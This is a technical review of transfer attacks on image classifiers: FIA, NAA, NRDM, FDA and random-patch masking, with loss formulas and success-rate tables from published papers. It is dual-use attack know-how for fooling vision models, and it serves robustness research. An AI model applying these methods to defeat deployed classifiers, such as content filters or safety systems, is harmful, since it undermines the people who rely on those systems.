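# Feature importance and neuron attribution objectives for transferable adversarial examples

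## Transfer attacks and the hidden features they disturb

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually faint pixel noise that a person doesn't notice but that changes the label the network assigns. An attacker who has the network's parameters can find such noise fairly easily, because the gradients show which way to change each pixel. An attacker without the parameters can compute the noise on another network and hope that the altered image fools both. Researchers call this a transfer attack, and it works often enough to be a security problem. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes its success to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image.

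Feature importance and neuron attribution attacks are a family of transfer attacks. The attacker picks a hidden layer of the available network, estimates how much each unit in that layer supports the correct label, and searches for noise that weakens the supporting units. The two best known are the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA, 2021) and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA, 2022). Both address weaknesses in older attacks on hidden layers but keep the same setting and optimizer.

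### Surrogate, target and budget

The network whose parameters the attacker can read is the surrogate model. The network that the attacker wants to fool, and cannot inspect, is the target model. (Papers also write "source model" for the surrogate and "victim model" for the target.) Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its true label and $x^{adv}$ the altered image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to every pixel:

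$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The limit on each change is usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Within that limit, the attacker can change each colour channel of each pixel separately, which gives about 150,000 values to choose for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that a given model misclassifies. For $N$ images and a model $f$,

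$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\right].$$

Transferability is an attack's success rate on target models. Most of the attacks here are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of transferability in its review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

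An attack's success rate can be misleading because models also misclassify some images that haven't been attacked. In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested several classifiers on 1,000 images similar to those in ImageNet, the field's standard photograph collection. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, misclassified 13.2% of the clean images and 18.7% after random noise was added at a budget of 16. An attack with a 20% success rate against VGG-16 would therefore have done little more than random noise.

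### The standard optimizer, and why it overfits

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the gradient of the classification loss $J$ with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM, or BIM in some papers) splits the budget into $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Dong and colleagues added momentum to this, and most feature attacks use the result, MI-FGSM, as their optimizer. It keeps a running direction $g$, with $g_0=0$ and $x_0^{adv}=x$:

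$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm puts the gradients on one scale, since their magnitudes vary a good deal over a run. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Setting $\mu=0$ reduces the method to I-FGSM, and $\mu=1$ is the common choice. The step size is $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, typically 1.6 over ten steps, and clipping keeps the image within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

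In the ordinary version $J$ is the cross-entropy of the surrogate's output, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The attacker climbs it. On the surrogate this goes almost perfectly, and elsewhere it goes badly. Dong and colleagues computed images on Inception-v3 and recorded these success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
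|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

(An adversarially trained model has seen adversarial images during training, which makes it harder to fool.) Taking many steps instead of one raises the success rate on the surrogate to 100% and lowers it on every other model in the table. Dong and colleagues describe this as a case of underfitting and overfitting. A single large step underfits because it assumes that the loss is linear around the image. Many greedy steps overfit because they lead into a local maximum of one network's loss surface, and another network, with different parameters, may not have a maximum there. Momentum averages the direction over the run, so no single irregularity in the surface determines it. The pattern persists in the 2026 benchmark, where I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50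 fool that network 99.6% of the time and Inception-v3 17.7% of the time.

Even with momentum, more than half of the images fail to fool Inception-v4. Two studies of hidden activations suggest what else might help. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) tracked how far the surrogate's hidden activations moved during an attack. Under I-FGSM, the displacement shrank over the iterations and Inception-v4's accuracy on the same images recovered, while under MI-FGSM the displacement persisted. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) used feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from hidden activations alone. After a strong iterative attack on the output, the reconstruction still looked remarkably like the one from the clean image, although the predicted label had changed.

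An attack on the output loss can flip the label while leaving most of what the hidden layers encode intact. Naseer and colleagues found a correlation, which doesn't prove that changing the hidden activations causes transfer. Zhou and colleagues had earlier used a loss computed partly from hidden activations. The later attacks by Naseer and colleagues and by Ganeshan and colleagues computed the whole loss from them.

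### Feature maps and the gradient of a logit

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of arrays, one per layer. The array that layer $k$ produces for image $x$ is a feature map, written $f_k(x)$. It has a height, a width and a number of channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position. A neuron is one entry, at one position in one channel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer conv3_3 of VGG-16, often used in this literature, has 56 by 56 positions and 256 channels, or about 800,000 neurons.

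At the far end the network produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Write $l(x,y)$ for the logit of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the hidden layer is

$$\Delta_k^x=\frac{\partial\, l(x,y)}{\partial f_k(x)} .$$

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that introduced FIA, start from this quantity. One backward pass yields it for all neurons at once, and it has the same shape as the feature map. A positive entry marks a neuron whose activation raises the label's logit (a positive feature), and a negative entry marks one whose activation lowers it (a negative feature). The size of the entry gives the slope. For small changes, with $j$ running over the neurons,

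$$l(x^{adv},y)\approx l(x,y)+\sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^x\left(f_{k,j}(x^{adv})-f_{k,j}(x)\right).$$

The approximation holds only near the clean image. A neuron with a small slope there can still matter a great deal once its activation has changed a lot, and much of the later work on weights is about this problem.

Most of the attacks use a middle layer, on the theory that early layers have not yet formed features of the classes, while the features in late layers are too specific to the one network. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that targeted attacks transferred best at intermediate depth for three surrogates, and that transfer varied with depth in much the same way whichever target they tried.

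### Pushing the features away from their clean values

Two of the early feature losses rewarded distance. TAP, the attack of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the cross-entropy and adds two terms to it:

$$J(x^{adv},y)+\lambda\sum_{d}\left\|T(f_d(x))-T(f_d(x^{adv}))\right\|_2+\eta\sum_i\left|R_i(x^{adv}-x)\right| .$$

The middle term measures how far the feature maps have moved, summed over many layers $d$. The function $T$ takes the square root of each activation's absolute value and keeps its sign, so that a few huge activations do not dominate the sum. In the last term, $R_i$ averages the perturbation over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Because the attacker maximizes the whole expression, this term favours smooth noise. The reasoning is that convolutions blur away fine-grained noise before it reaches the output.

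Zhou and colleagues justify the distance term by pointing to vanishing gradients, where the gradient of the output loss with respect to the image becomes tiny in a deep network. This explanation is a little odd, because their optimizer, I-FGSM, uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient that is small everywhere does not shorten the step. TAP still worked well with Inception-v3 as surrogate, reducing Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% under I-FGSM and 47.3% under MI-FGSM. Smoothing alone did slightly worse than I-FGSM on that target, so the distance term presumably accounts for most of the improvement there. With VGG-16 as surrogate, TAP lost its advantage, and Inception-v4 kept 28.1% accuracy under TAP and 24.5% under I-FGSM.

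NRDM, the neural representation distortion method of Naseer and colleagues, drops everything except the distance, and measures it at one layer:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \left\|f_k(x^{adv})-f_k(x)\right\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Naseer and colleagues used layer conv3_3 of VGG-16; adding more layers took more time and brought no notable gain. They left labels out of the loss because they wanted images that would also fool object detectors and segmentation networks, many of which build on the same pretrained features.

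Leaving out the label has a price, which begins at the first step. Square the distance and differentiate it with respect to the image, writing $D_k$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_{x^{adv}}\left\|f_k(x^{adv})-f_k(x)\right\|_2^2=2\,D_k^{\top}\left(f_k(x^{adv})-f_k(x)\right).$$

At the clean image, the bracketed term is zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero. The unsquared distance has a kink there, so its gradient is undefined. NRDM therefore adds random noise to the image before the first step, which creates a displacement that the optimizer can enlarge. This noise partly determines the direction in which the features move. TAP does not need the noise because its cross-entropy term provides a gradient from the start.

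The more serious problem is that distance has no sign, so lowering a neuron's activation adds as much to the sum as raising it by the same amount. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced NAA in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, explain that a middle layer contains both positive and negative features, and that an attacker trying to cause a misclassification should suppress the positive ones and strengthen the negative ones. NRDM rewards suppressing either kind equally, even though suppressing a negative feature helps the correct label.

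### Guessing which features support the label

Ganeshan and colleagues tried to supply the missing sign. Their Feature Disruptive Attack, FDA, sorts the neurons of a layer into those that support the current prediction and those that do not, then lowers the supporters and raises the others. (The attack of Inkawhich and colleagues has the same initials and is a different method.) To sort them, FDA compares each neuron's clean activation with $C_k(h,w)$, the mean over all channels at the same position $(h,w)$. For one layer the attacker maximizes

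$$\log\left\|\left\{f_k(x^{adv})_{h,w,c}: f_k(x)_{h,w,c}<C_k(h,w)\right\}\right\|_2-\log\left\|\left\{f_k(x^{adv})_{h,w,c}: f_k(x)_{h,w,c}>C_k(h,w)\right\}\right\|_2 ,$$

and the original attack adds up this expression over every non-linearity in the network.

FDA disrupts features more than PGD, a standard iterative attack on the output. Just before the classification layer of a ResNet-152, the cosine distance between clean and adversarial features was 0.81 under FDA and at most 0.60 under three versions of PGD. On Inception-v3 the difference was small, 0.55 for FDA against 0.51 for PGD. These distances were measured on the network under attack, so they do not show that the images transfer to other networks.

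FDA's weak point is its sorting rule. Ganeshan and colleagues concede that a high activation does not always support the prediction, but they call the rule a usable approximation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three channels at one position have activations of 6, 2 and 1, and that the gradients of the correct label's logit with respect to them are −0.5, 2 and 0. The mean activation is 3, so FDA lowers the first neuron and raises the other two. By the linear approximation, lowering the first by one unit adds 0.5 to the logit and raising the second by one unit adds 2, so both changes would help the correct label.

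Even when the signs are right, FDA doesn't measure how much a neuron matters. Zhang and colleagues object that it gives all neurons the same importance apart from the sign, which is nearly but not exactly right. The derivative of $\log\|a\|_2$ with respect to one activation $a_j$ is $a_j/\|a\|_2^2$, so neurons with large activations affect the loss more, regardless of their effect on the label.

Wang and colleagues ran NRDM and FDA as baselines in the FIA paper. In attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, NRDM succeeded on 60.3% of the images, FDA on 42.4% and plain MI-FGSM on 41.6%. From VGG-16 to Inception-v4 the order reversed, with MI-FGSM at 81.1%, FDA at 76.7% and NRDM at 72.8%. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a better choice of layer might have improved the baselines. Still, the results suggest that disturbing hidden features is not enough by itself,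 and FDA, which guesses at the sign, did not reliably beat NRDM, which uses no sign.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, use the label's gradient to find features that other architectures are likely to rely on too, and corrupt those first. They represent the surrogate's attention with a Grad-CAM map, a heat map of the regions that count towards a class. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a channel, multiplies the channel by that average, then adds up the channels and keeps only positive totals. The attack adds a term to its objective for the difference between the maps of the clean and adversarial images. The gradient gives each channel a weight with a sign and a magnitude, but all neurons in the channel share that weight, and the summed map doesn't show their individual contributions.

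### A weight for every neuron

The next move was to give each neuron its own weight and drop the distance. Let $w_j$ be the weight of neuron $j$, positive if the neuron supports the correct label and negative if it works against it. The full array of weights is the weight map, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x^{adv})=\sum_j w_j\, f_{k,j}(x^{adv}) .$$

The attacker minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, usually with MI-FGSM, replacing $J$ with $\mathcal{L}$ and subtracting the step instead of adding it. This lowers neurons with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, with most of the limited budget going to neurons with large weights. In the invented case, with the logit gradients as weights, the loss is $-0.5\cdot 6+2\cdot 2+0\cdot 1=1$, and the quickest way to reduce it is to lower the second neuron, which FDA would have raised. The gradient at the clean image is $\sum_j w_j\nabla_x f_{k,j}(x)$,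 which is generally nonzero, so the attack doesn't need a random start.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) already used a loss of this form. Its attack starts from an existing adversarial image and enlarges that image's effect at a chosen layer by maximizing the projection of the new feature displacement onto the old one. This projection is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, with the old displacement as the weights.

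Logit gradients are the more obvious weights, but taken raw from the clean image they change less than one might think. If every path from the image to the output runs through layer $k$, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^x\,\nabla_x f_{k,j}(x)=\nabla_x\, l(x,y),$$

and the first step of the feature attack is then identical to the first step of an attack on the logit itself. The two separate only afterwards, because the feature attack holds its weights fixed and the logit attack recomputes them. Moving the loss to a hidden layer is therefore no guarantee against overfitting the surrogate. Wang and colleagues, looking at raw gradients in VGG-16, saw large values scattered over regions away from the object, and suspected that these belonged to that one network.

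The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights. FIA averages the gradient over randomly masked copies of the image. NAA averages it along a path from a blank image to the input, and measures activations relative to the blank image. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, argue that weights fixed at the start no longer describe the network once the image has changed, so they update them as the attack runs.

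## Weights from masked copies of the image

FIA computes its weights from many masked copies of the image instead of the image itself. Wang and colleagues reason that a gradient entry tied to the object should change little under light masking, because the object's structure and texture survive it, while an entry that reflects a peculiarity of the surrogate should vary from copy to copy. Adding up the gradients from enough copies should then cancel the entries that vary.

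### From masks to a perturbation

Each masked copy is the image $x$ with randomly chosen pixel values set to zero. Let $M$ be an array of zeros and ones, the same size as the image, in which each entry is zero with probability $p_d$, the drop probability. The copy is the entry-by-entry product $x\odot M$. At $p_d=0.3$, a copy of a 224 by 224 image loses roughly 45,000 of its 150,000 values.

The attacker draws $N$ masks, runs each masked copy through the surrogate, and computes the gradient of the correct label's logit with respect to the feature map at layer $k$. The weight map is the sum of these gradients divided by its own length. Wang and colleagues call it the aggregate gradient. With $M_i$ for the $i$-th mask and $S$ for the sum, the computation is

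$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, l(x\odot M_i,\,y)}{\partial f_k(x\odot M_i)},\qquad C=\|S\|_2,\qquad \bar\Delta_k^x=\frac{S}{C}.$$

The attacker uses the masks only to compute the weights, then keeps the weights fixed as the $w_j$ in the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}$ and minimizes it with MI-FGSM, starting from the unmasked image. Because the weights are fixed, each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the layers up to $k$.

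Dividing by $C$ looks as if it should matter, but it has no effect on the attack. Suppose the attacker multiplies the whole weight map by some positive number $c$. The loss and its gradient both grow by the factor $c$, and MI-FGSM then divides the gradient by its $L_1$ norm:

$$\frac{c\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}}{\|c\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1}=\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1}.$$

Neither the running direction $g$ at any step nor the finished image changes, apart from rounding. Using the sum of the gradients instead of their mean also makes no difference, because only the signs of the weights and the ratios between them matter. The scale would matter if the attacker added a second term to the loss, such as the cross-entropy, because the balance between the two terms would then depend on $C$.

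Masking does more to the image than add noise. Each entry of $M$ has mean $1-p_d$ and variance $p_d(1-p_d)$, so a masked copy is

$$x\odot M=(1-p_d)\,x+r,$$

where $r$ has mean zero and, at pixel value $x_i$, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_d(1-p_d)}\,|x_i|$. With $p_d=0.3$, the average copy is the original image at 70% strength, and the individual values scatter around that by 46% of their original size. FIA therefore measures gradients at random points around a faded version of the image. (NAA keeps the fading and drops the randomness, by moving in a straight line from a blank image to the input.)

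### Four copies and three neurons

A small invented case shows what the sum keeps and what it discards. Take three neurons and four masked copies, with these gradients:

| Neuron | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Sum | Weight after dividing by $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Unstable | 1.5 | −1.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

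Here $C=\sqrt{3.2^2+0^2+2.0^2}\approx 3.77$. An attacker who used only copy 1 would give the unstable neuron the largest weight and mainly try to lower its activation, while one who used only copy 2 would mainly try to raise it. Over the four copies the neuron's gradients cancel, so FIA gives it zero weight. Real gradients rarely cancel exactly, but the remainder shrinks relative to the stable entries as $N$ grows.

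The background neuron's weight is still more than half the object neuron's. Suppose the background neuron responds to the water behind a boat, and the surrogate has learned that water goes with boats. Deleting 30% of the pixel values still leaves plenty of water, so the gradient hardly changes from copy to copy. The sum selects neurons whose gradients are stable under masking, whether or not they respond to the object, because nothing in the computation locates the object.

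Some of those other reasons are a problem for FIA because all $N$ copies pass through the same network. If an oddity in its parameters has an effect that doesn't depend on which pixels are missing, that effect will appear in every gradient and remain in the sum. The water neuron may be less of a problem. If other networks trained on the same photographs also rely on water, disturbing that feature could help the image transfer, even though water isn't part of the boat.

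### The 2021 results

Wang and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They used the usual budget of 16 over ten steps, with 30 masked copies, and set $p_d$ to 0.3 against ordinary targets and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. (Their published code takes the probability of keeping a value, so the first setting appears there as 0.7.) Using two settings gives the attacker a little extra knowledge, since a real one might not know whether the target was adversarially trained. The 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues uses the same images, budget and number of steps, but its default surrogate is ResNet-50, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones below.

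The table gives percentage success rates on ordinary targets. PIDIM attacks the output loss by combining two earlier techniques. It randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and moves any change that would exceed the budget onto neighbouring pixels.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | NRDM | PIDIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
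| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 57.7 | 71.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v4 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v4 | 48.2 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 89.5 | 95.6 |

FIA beat NRDM and FDA in every pairing Wang and colleagues tested, and PIDIM in most. On ordinary targets, they reported an average improvement of 9.5% over the best earlier attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, FIA's success rate was twice that of MI-FGSM.

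The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Switching from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on Inception-v4 from 41.6% to 81.1%, nearly the same improvement as switching from MI-FGSM to FIA. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models make better surrogates because larger ones give the optimizer a larger space to search, with more local optima where it can get stuck. However, VGG-16 is smaller than the other three surrogates only in its number of layers, and it has more parameters than any of them.

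FIA was also somewhat less successful on the surrogate itself. It fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 89.2% of the time, against 99.3% for MI-FGSM, but still transferred far better, as one would expect from an attack that overfits the surrogate less.

#### Counting the extra gradients

FIA computes 30 gradients before its first step, and the baselines in the table don't. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues gave the baselines 40 iterations each, to match FIA's 30 copies plus ten steps. With Inception-v3 as surrogate the rates were as follows, with the ten-step rates in brackets:

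| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 40 steps | 37.3 (41.6) | 27.5 (29.7) | 39.2 (38.6) |
| DIM, 40 steps | 77.3 (64.6) | 44.5 (36.3) | 59.0 (47.6) |
| NRDM, 40 steps | 74.8 (60.3) | 31.4 (31.8) | 42.9 (38.5) |
| FIA, 30 copies and 10 steps | 83.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 |

Wang and colleagues say the baselines tend to get worse with more iterations because they overfit. That holds for MI-FGSM on most targets, but DIM, the resizing and padding half of PIDIM, improved a good deal, and so did NRDM on Inception-v4. FIA's lead over NRDM on Inception-v4 shrinks from 23 points to 9 with more iterations, so a large part of the initial gap came from stopping NRDM early. On ResNet-152 the lead stays at 33 points however long NRDM runs. The weights seem to help most when the target's architecture is unlike the surrogate's.

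The supplement also compares FIA with a stronger rival, SI-NI-TI-DIM, which attacks the output loss with four techniques at once. It averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image, looks ahead along the momentum direction, smooths the gradient to imitate shifts of the image, and randomly resizes and pads the image. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, it reached 82.4% on Inception-v4, a point below FIA, and 80.7% on VGG-16, nine points above FIA. It led on four of the six targets, so an attacker can reach FIA's level of transfer without using a hidden layer. Combining the two attacks raised the rates to 89.8% on Inception-v4 and 90.8% on VGG-16, which suggests that they improve transfer in different ways.

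### What the averaging adds

The comparison with NRDM changes several things at once, so Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation with three losses, each of which the attacker maximizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\sum_j\left|f_{k,j}(x)-f_{k,j}(x^{adv})\right|,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\sum_j\Delta_{k,j}^{x}\left(f_{k,j}(x)-f_{k,j}(x^{adv})\right),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3=\sum_j\bar\Delta_{k,j}^{x}\left(f_{k,j}(x)-f_{k,j}(x^{adv})\right).$$

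The first loss is plain distance. The second weights each neuron by the raw gradient from the clean image, and the third uses the aggregate gradient instead. Since $f_k(x)$ doesn't change during the attack, maximizing $\mathcal{L}_3$ is equivalent to minimizing FIA's own loss. Wang and colleagues found that $\mathcal{L}_3$ beat both alternatives by a large margin on every target.

$\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ differ only in whether the gradients come from the clean image or from masked copies. Comparing them rules out the possibility that FIA gains merely by putting a signed weight on every neuron, because raw gradients do that too.

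Setting $p_d=0$ in FIA makes all the copies identical to the clean image and turns $\mathcal{L}_3$ into $\mathcal{L}_2$. At $p_d=1$ every copy is blank, so the gradients no longer depend on the image. If masking helps, the best drop probability lies between these extremes. Wang and colleagues varied $p_d$ from 0.1 to 0.5 with Inception-v3 as surrogate and found that 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against ordinary targets and around 0.1 against adversarially trained ones. The success rate dropped sharply at 0.5, which they attributed to the loss of the image's structure.

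They also varied $N$ from 5 to 40 and settled on 30. More copies generally helped, but the gains levelled off. This is consistent with the idea that the sum cancels fluctuations, but also with other explanations. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of cancelling from the effect of fading, since masked copies are fainter than the original image on average. Testing a single masked copy and a single unmasked copy at 70% strength would help.

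#### Other kinds of damage

Random masking did much better than the alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. In transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, they recorded these success rates:

| Damage to the copies | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random masking | 83.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.8 |
| Median filter | 62.5 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 60.2 |
| JPEG compression | 59.8 |

The bottom three are deterministic. At a fixed strength, a median filter produces the same copy every time, so averaging 30 identical gradients cancels nothing. That may be why all three results are close to the 60.3% that NRDM achieved with no weights. The results also suggest that removing fine detail isn't enough and that the copies need to differ from one another.

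Gaussian noise does vary from copy to copy, so its 18-point deficit is harder to explain. The noise may have been too weak, but the supplement doesn't give its strength. *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution*, a later work on the same kind of weights, varied the standard deviation of Gaussian noise and found the highest success rates at 48 on ordinary targets and 32 on robust ones. Another possible reason is that the noise from masking grows with the pixel's value, while Gaussian noise has the same size everywhere and doesn't fade the image.

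#### The layer

FIA's success also depends heavily on the layer. Wang and colleagues tried several in Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and found that middle layers transferred best, as Inkawhich and colleagues had found for targeted attacks. The usual explanation doesn't identify a particular layer, so Wang and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers for each surrogate and chose among them based on results. They chose Mixed_5b in Inception-v3, conv3_3 in VGG-16, Conv_4a in Inception-ResNet-v2, and the last layer of the second block in ResNet-152. An attacker who can't test candidate layers on any target would have to guess, or tune the layer on some other model and hope that it also works on the target.

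### Adding input transformations

FIA changes the loss, and techniques such as random resizing change how the optimizer computes its gradient, so an attacker can use both. On ordinary targets, Wang and colleagues found that adding PIDIM to FIA always helped, typically by a few points. On adversarially trained targets they added PITIDIM, which is PIDIM plus TIM, a technique that smooths the gradient with a kernel 15 pixels wide to imitate shifts of the image. The results were mixed:

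| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | PITIDIM | FIA | FIA + PITIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Adv-Inc-v3 | 22.9 | 41.6 | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Ens-IncRes-v2 | 7.8 | 31.4 | 23.5 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Adv-Inc-v3 | 36.9 | 51.9 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Ens-IncRes-v2 | 22.0 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | Adv-Inc-v3 | 64.3 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| VGG-16 | Ens-IncRes-v2 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 | 67.0 |

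Adv-Inc-v3 is an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Ens-IncRes-v2 is an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with adversarial images from several other models, and it was the hardest of the five robust targets.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the added transformations lowered FIA's success rate on all five models. On Adv-Inc-v3, it fell from 87.8% to 74.7%. FIA's loss is probably not the cause, because the same transformations also lowered MI-FGSM's rate on this surrogate, from 64.3% to 51.0%. On Adv-Inc-v3, TIM alone lowered MI-FGSM's rate to 52.8%, and PIM, which pushes excess noise onto neighbouring pixels, lowered it to 51.9%. Resizing and padding raised it to 69.9%. TIM and PIM both spread the noise over a neighbourhood of pixels, which seems to hurt more than it helps for images made on VGG-16.

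The transformations are almost essential when the source model is Inception-v3. FIA alone reached 23.5% on Ens-IncRes-v2, less than PITIDIM reached without feature weights. It did even worse against one of the top three defences from the 2017 competition, which uses a trained denoiser to clean the image before classifying it. FIA succeeded on 15.4% of the images there, SI-NI-TI-DIM on 51.0%, and the two combined on 68.1%.

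When Wang and colleagues combined VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as surrogates, FIA's success rate on Adv-Inc-v3 rose to 90.9%, only three points higher than with VGG-16 alone.

### Masking patches instead of pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so deleting one destroys little information. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) base their Random Patch Attack (RPA) on this observation in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*. They argue that details peculiar to the surrogate can survive pixel-by-pixel masking because the remaining neighbours still carry them, and that scattered deletions also introduce noise into the weights.

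RPA uses the same gradients, sum, normalization and MI-FGSM steps as FIA, but different masks. It divides a mask of ones into a grid of square patches, $n$ pixels on a side, then selects patches at random with probability $p_m$ and replaces their values with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As in FIA, the masked copy is the product of image and mask, so RPA dims the selected patches by random amounts and rarely blacks them out. The side length rotates through 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels over $N=60$ copies, with 15 copies at each size. Zhang, Tan and colleagues recommend keeping $n$ below 10 so that the masks disturb small details but leave the object recognizable.

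Single-pixel masks and patch masks affect small regions of the image differently. A small convolutional filter covers a block of 3 by 3 pixels. With a drop probability of 0.3, and assuming for simplicity that a mask treats a pixel's three colour values together, single-pixel masks leave the whole block intact with probability $0.7^9$, about 4%, and remove it entirely with probability $0.3^9$, about 1 in 50,000. Almost every filter position therefore receives a slightly corrupted input. Masks made of 7 by 7 pixel patches leave the block intact about 58% of the time and otherwise remove a large connected part or all of it.

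Pixel masks thus keep the coarse layout but degrade fine texture across the whole image, while patch masks disturb fine texture strongly in a few places and keep it elsewhere. A texture detail a few pixels wide survives in noisy form in almost every FIA copy, whereas in RPA it fades in some copies and not in others. If the features specific to the surrogate are mostly small local details, patch masks should make their gradients vary more between copies, so more of them should cancel in the sum. This is a hypothesis about the features, and the success rates can support it only indirectly.

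RPA also damages each pixel less than FIA does. At $p_m=0.3$, its pixel multiplier has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 in FIA. Comparing the two attacks therefore does not separate the effects of the shape of the damage, its strength and the number of copies.

#### How much the patches help

Zhang, Tan and colleagues used the same images, budget, steps and layers as the FIA paper and ran FIA again for comparison. These are some of their success rates, in percent:

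| Surrogate | Target | FIA | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adv-Inc-v3 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | PiT-S | 42.8 | 51.1 |

PiT-S is a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of the image with one another rather than relying mainly on convolutions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier attacks of 2.9% on ordinary convolutional networks, 4.7% on adversarially trained ones and 4.6% on vision transformers. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 85% has a standard error of about one point, so a two-point gain in a single pairing is weak evidence, but the eight-point gains are much too large to attribute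 to sampling error.

Doubling the number of copies could account for some of this, though probably not much, since FIA's gains had levelled off by 30 or 40 copies. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues raised $N$ from 10 to 70 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the success rate rose, then flattened, and sometimes dipped at the end. They preferred $p_m$ between 0.3 and 0.4 for ordinary targets and between 0.1 and 0.3 for adversarially trained models and transformers, so lighter masking again worked better against robust targets.

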